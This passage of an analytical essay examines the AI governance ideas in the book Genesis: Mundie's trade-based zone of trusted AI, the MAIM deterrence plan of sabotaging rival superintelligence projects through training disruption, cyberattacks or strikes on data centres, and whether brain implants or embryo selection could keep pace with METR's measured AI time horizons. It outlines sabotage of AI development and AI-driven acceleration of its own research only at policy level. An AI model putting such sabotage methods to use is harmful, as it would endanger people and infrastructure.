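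Mundie's main answer is trade. At Oxford he set out an "architecture of trust" with technical and legal strategies, international adjudication and policies to support it, geopolitical analysis, and enforced non-proliferation. As Friedman explains it, the United States and China would set up three working groups, for technology, law and diplomacy. They would then create a zone of trusted AI, and anyone who wanted to trade or connect with it would have to meet its standards. Mundie told Starling Insights that without such a system, countries can only ban the products they distrust, which leads towards economic isolation.

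Trade gives a company that exports cars or medical devices a good reason to comply, but it has less influence over a military laboratory that sells nothing. It also works badly if the violator is the United States or China, since the zone depends on both. A country that expected superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to bring it lasting dominance might think that was worth the lost exports.

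Mundie has also looked for support outside government. In an interview that Faggella introduces in *Co-Evolution with AI*, he and Mundie discuss how governance could grow from commercial pressure and cooperation between companies in different countries, with regulators following later. By January 2026, the trust framework had become part of a research initiative at Stanford, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026).

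The two governments also share a reason to cooperate. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Mundie says each country can already shut down the other's electricity grid, so each deters the other. AI agents could give small groups of attackers similar power at little cost. In June, Ferguson (2026) still saw little sign of an arms control agreement. But a month later, Pentland wrote that the two countries had recently agreed to develop compatible systems for trustworthy AI agents in trade and finance. That agreement is close to Mundie's approach of starting with commerce, though it doesn't limit the development of superintelligence.

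Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a safety pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also holding back.

### Schmidt's turn to deterrence

Four months after *Genesis* appeared, Schmidt joined Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, in proposing that states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly disrupt the training of a model, launch cyberattacks or physically attack data centres. Knowing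 this, each state would have less reason to try.

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a moratorium because states would have no reliable way to enforce it. It also rejects an attempt by one country to monopolise superintelligence, because rivals would try to stop it. Its alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is supposed to work without goodwill, so it answers the Spectator's question about enforcement more directly than anything in Mundie's plan.

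They also differ from *Genesis* on how AI should behave. "We do not need to embed ethics into AI," they write. They prefer legal duties like those that bind people, such as taking reasonable care and being loyal to the person one acts for. They suggest that a citizens' assembly deliberate on wider questions of value. This largely avoids the problem of teaching doxa, but laws still differ between countries. In the siblings' case, a duty of loyalty to the patient would require the clinic's system to keep the brother's secret, but Country B's law would still require it to warn his sister.

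For deterrence to work, a state must be able to see what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge. States must also know which actions will provoke an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is easy to recognise, a more capable AI model may look from outside like any other large computing project.

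The threat must also be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a researcher at the think tank RAND argues that it isn't, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain. Better security normally makes AI safer by preventing model theft, but in this case it would make war more likely.

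Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, since no great power would stand by while a rival gained an overwhelming advantage. They propose measures to make those threats more stable. They may be right that states will be tempted to attack, but threats that arise naturally can still fail to deter, especially if neither side knows how close the other is to superintelligence.

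Even successful deterrence would only provide time. *Superintelligence Strategy* eventually allows for a slow, supervised path to superintelligence, and people would still need a way to control the resulting system. In a March 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt still called for human values, along with political will, to guide the technology.

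## What critics said, and whether biology could keep pace

Newspapers gave the enhancement passages more prominence than the book does. The Washington Times described the rise of "superhuman" people as a major topic of concern in *Genesis*, although the book covers it in one section of its last chapter. The New York Sun's *Henry Kissinger Book* (2024) drew on that report under a headline about preparing for "superhuman" people to control the Earth. The headline misstates what Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie fear, since they discuss superhumans as a possible response to more capable machines.

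Losey was glad that *Genesis* rejects extreme self-redesign. He summed up the book's plan to encode an understanding of human nature in machines as "Know Thyself". He did not ask whether enhancement could work in time if people chose it.

Several other reviewers said little about the theme. Publishers Weekly mentioned gene editing only as a way to extend lifespans. Its main complaints were that the book was "warmed-over" and offered little evidence, and it called the advice to develop AI in line with humanity's moral convictions "a vague cop-out". Library Journal also found the claims poorly supported and warned that some readers might think the book never got beyond hypothesis. Kirkus was kinder and praised the book's "astute if often oddball insights". It repeated a claim that the average AI supercomputer is 120 million times faster than the brain, but did not discuss whether people should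 try to catch up. The New York Journal of Books disliked the hyperbole and thought some of the scenarios might already be out of date. It considered the need for alignment the book's key insight.

One reviewer objected more pointedly that anyone who hopes brain–computer interfaces will help people live in symbiosis with AI either overrates the interfaces or underrates how fast AI is improving. Unlike the objections raised in *Genesis* itself, this one would apply even to a safe enhancement available to everyone, because the enhancement might arrive too late to help.

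### What brain implants can do

Few people have an implant that connects their brain to a computer. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, a review of trials between 1998 and 2023, found 67 participants in 21 research groups. Mariska Vansteensel of University Medical Center Utrecht estimated that there were about 150 by mid-2026, as reported in The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*. At that rate, the number doubles in a little over two years and would reach about 2,000 by late 2034.

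A successful product could spread much faster. In 2026, China became the first country to approve a brain implant for medical use outside trials. Indiana University describes it as a coin-sized device that lets people with spinal cord injuries control a robotic glove. In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that regulators have now allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

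Brain implants have already changed some patients' lives. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has spoken through one for more than 3,800 hours over two years, at an average of 56 words a minute, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. He also works full time. Two paralysed participants in another research programme, BrainGate, typed at up to 22 words a minute. But people usually talk at around 150 words a minute, so a healthy person using Harrell's implant instead of talking would communicate at little more than a third of the speed.

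People with brain implants may already be able to move a cursor faster than healthy people. Jin (2026), in the Russian news report *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, gives Neuralink's record as 11.32 bits a second, equivalent to picking one of about 2,500 equally likely options every second. Neuralink says most people without motor impairments are slower. However, faster cursor control doesn't improve anyone's ability to decide what to select.

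The connection could become much faster. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* gives a benchmark of more than 200 bits a second for its own device, which the company says is 10 to 20 times the rate in BrainGate or Neuralink trials. The benchmark measures how much information the device can collect, and a person would communicate at that rate only if they could form intentions as quickly.

These devices also carry information in the less useful direction for keeping up with AI. Mundie complained that people take in knowledge slowly, through their eyes and ears. Harrell's implant and Neuralink's read signals from the brain, so their users still learn by looking and listening. Vance, in *The Merge*, presents Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as someone with AI fused into his brain. But the device let Arbaugh, who had been paralysed for eight years, move a cursor, browse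 the web and play video games by thinking.

The trials in the review all aimed to restore or rehabilitate functions such as movement, touch and speech. They provide no evidence that an implant would improve a healthy person's memory or reasoning. Nobody knows how long the benefits last. In some people with ALS, implants helped at first and later stopped working, for reasons researchers don't understand.

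### What genetics could add

Parents can already try to influence a child's intelligence without editing any genes. They create several embryos through in vitro fertilisation, have a laboratory calculate a genetic score for each, and choose the embryo with the highest score. Some American companies sell this service. The average gain in IQ points is roughly

gain = *i* × 15 × √(*r*² ÷ 2).

Here *i* is how far the best embryo's score is likely to exceed the group's average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and *r*² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the score explains. The formula halves this share because the genetic variance between siblings is only about half that between unrelated people.

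If a score explained 10% of the differences in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 5 points on average. With a far better score that explained 50%, the gain would be about 11.5 points. That would be a large benefit for one child, putting an otherwise average child ahead of roughly three-quarters of the population, but still well within the ordinary human range. Actual gains would usually be smaller, because some embryos do not survive and the scores partly reflect the homes people grew up in.

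Heritable editing could in principle achieve more, because it could introduce variants that neither parent carries. But thousands of variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly, and it is hard to tell which ones cause the effect and which are only correlated with it. Scientists would also have to make many changes to one embryo without damaging anything else.

In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births of gene-edited children, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China and Britain prohibit doctors from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would do so. Governments could repeal these rules quickly if they came to see enhancement as a matter of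 survival, but scientists would still need to learn which edits to make.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

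METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates a horizon:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people need.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

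A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and AI usually finishes faster. It also doesn't apply to every kind of work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to operate a computer by sight. One model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

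Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Models could therefore improve their horizons from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some earlier growth look less impressive, but it matters less for today's best models, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes.

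The human times are also uncertain, because METR has few human attempts at many tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, AI time horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so the error would hardly matter compared with the length of a human childhood.

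Data from AI companies pose a more serious challenge. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated, which would make the delay grow over time. Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

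### The child who would be nine

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie warn that people have a decade "at most" to get things right, The Spectator reports. Counting from the book's publication in November 2024, that decade ends in November 2034. A child conceived at publication would have been born in August 2025 and would be nine when the decade ended. Even with perfect enhancements, a nine-year-old could not supervise AI systems or negotiate a treaty. If the three writers meant the decade to start when they finished the manuscript, about a year before publication, the child would be only eight.

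Starting from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, AI would need about 6.2 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The table shows when that would happen at different doubling rates, and how old the child would be.

| Horizon doubles every | AI reaches 2,000 hours | Child's age |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November figure) | Autumn 2028 | 3 |
| 6.5 months (METR's earlier long-run trend) | Spring 2030 | 4 |
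| 12 months | Early 2033 | 7 |
| 36 months | Mid-2045 | 19 |

The dates are rough, and METR warns against reading too much into horizons of months or years. For example, its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take months require people to work together. A system with a 2,000-hour horizon might still be a poor substitute for an employee. But AI could improve at less than a third of the current rate and still reach that horizon while the child was in primary school.

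The comparison is less damaging to *Genesis* than it first appears. *Genesis* calls coevolution a "longer-term project" in a passage quoted by The Washington Times, so the decade may have been meant as a deadline for aligning AI and reaching international agreements. The timing is a bigger problem for people who want heritable enhancement as a defence against AI in the 2030s, since any child conceived from now on would be no older than seven when the decade ends. Adults could use implants, but engineers would have only about eight years to turn devices that restore lost abilities into devices that improve healthy minds.

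### Could biology speed up?

AI might also make biology advance much faster. Mundie expects a century of medical progress in ten years, and AI is already improving implants. According to Jin, Neuralink trained a model on brain signals from participants who had used their implants for more than 50,000 hours. Some of them went from recalibrating their devices for 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week. Better AI might also help scientists find useful gene edits or design treatments that work in adults.

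AI can speed up design and analysis more easily than biological growth. Pregnancy takes nine months, during which AI's time horizon would grow almost sixfold at the current rate. Testing whether an edit is safe takes longer, because some harms might not appear until the child grows up or has children. Simulations and animal tests could rule out many bad edits, but researchers could not be sure that a child would remain healthy at 30 without waiting. An implant trial can finish sooner, though doctors would still need years of follow-up to learn whether the device kept working.

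AI also speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was helping one of its leading developers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that progress was roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. If it is right, even doubling the pace of biology would only offset the acceleration in AI.

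Enhancement could catch up only if biology sped up by more than AI does. That is conceivable if AI research runs into obstacles that don't affect biology, such as a shortage of computer chips. Catching up is more plausible for implants than for inherited changes, because engineers can replace a device every few years.

### Could AI slow down?

An agreement to slow AI could give biology more time, but the slowdown would have to be large. In the last row of the table, AI's time horizon doubles every three years, a tenfold slowdown, and reaches 2,000 hours at about the time the child born in 2025 becomes an adult. A pause of a year or two would help with implants or alignment but would make almost no difference to heritable enhancement.

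The Spectator's reviewer doubted that the United States and China would make much progress toward such an agreement. Their AI talks in 2024 were unproductive, although the two presidents agreed that year that humans must remain in the nuclear chain of command. The United States was also trying to slow China's progress by denying it advanced chips. That may delay China, but it gives the United States no reason to slow down. An effective agreement would have to restrain both countries for many years, and the longer it lasted, the more either might gain by breaking it.

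A slowdown could also delay the biological advances that AI is supposed to bring. Governments might avoid this by restricting general-purpose systems while allowing specialised ones that decode brain signals or predict the effects of gene edits. Inspectors would then have to tell a large biology project from an attempt to build a more general AI, and both could use the same chips.
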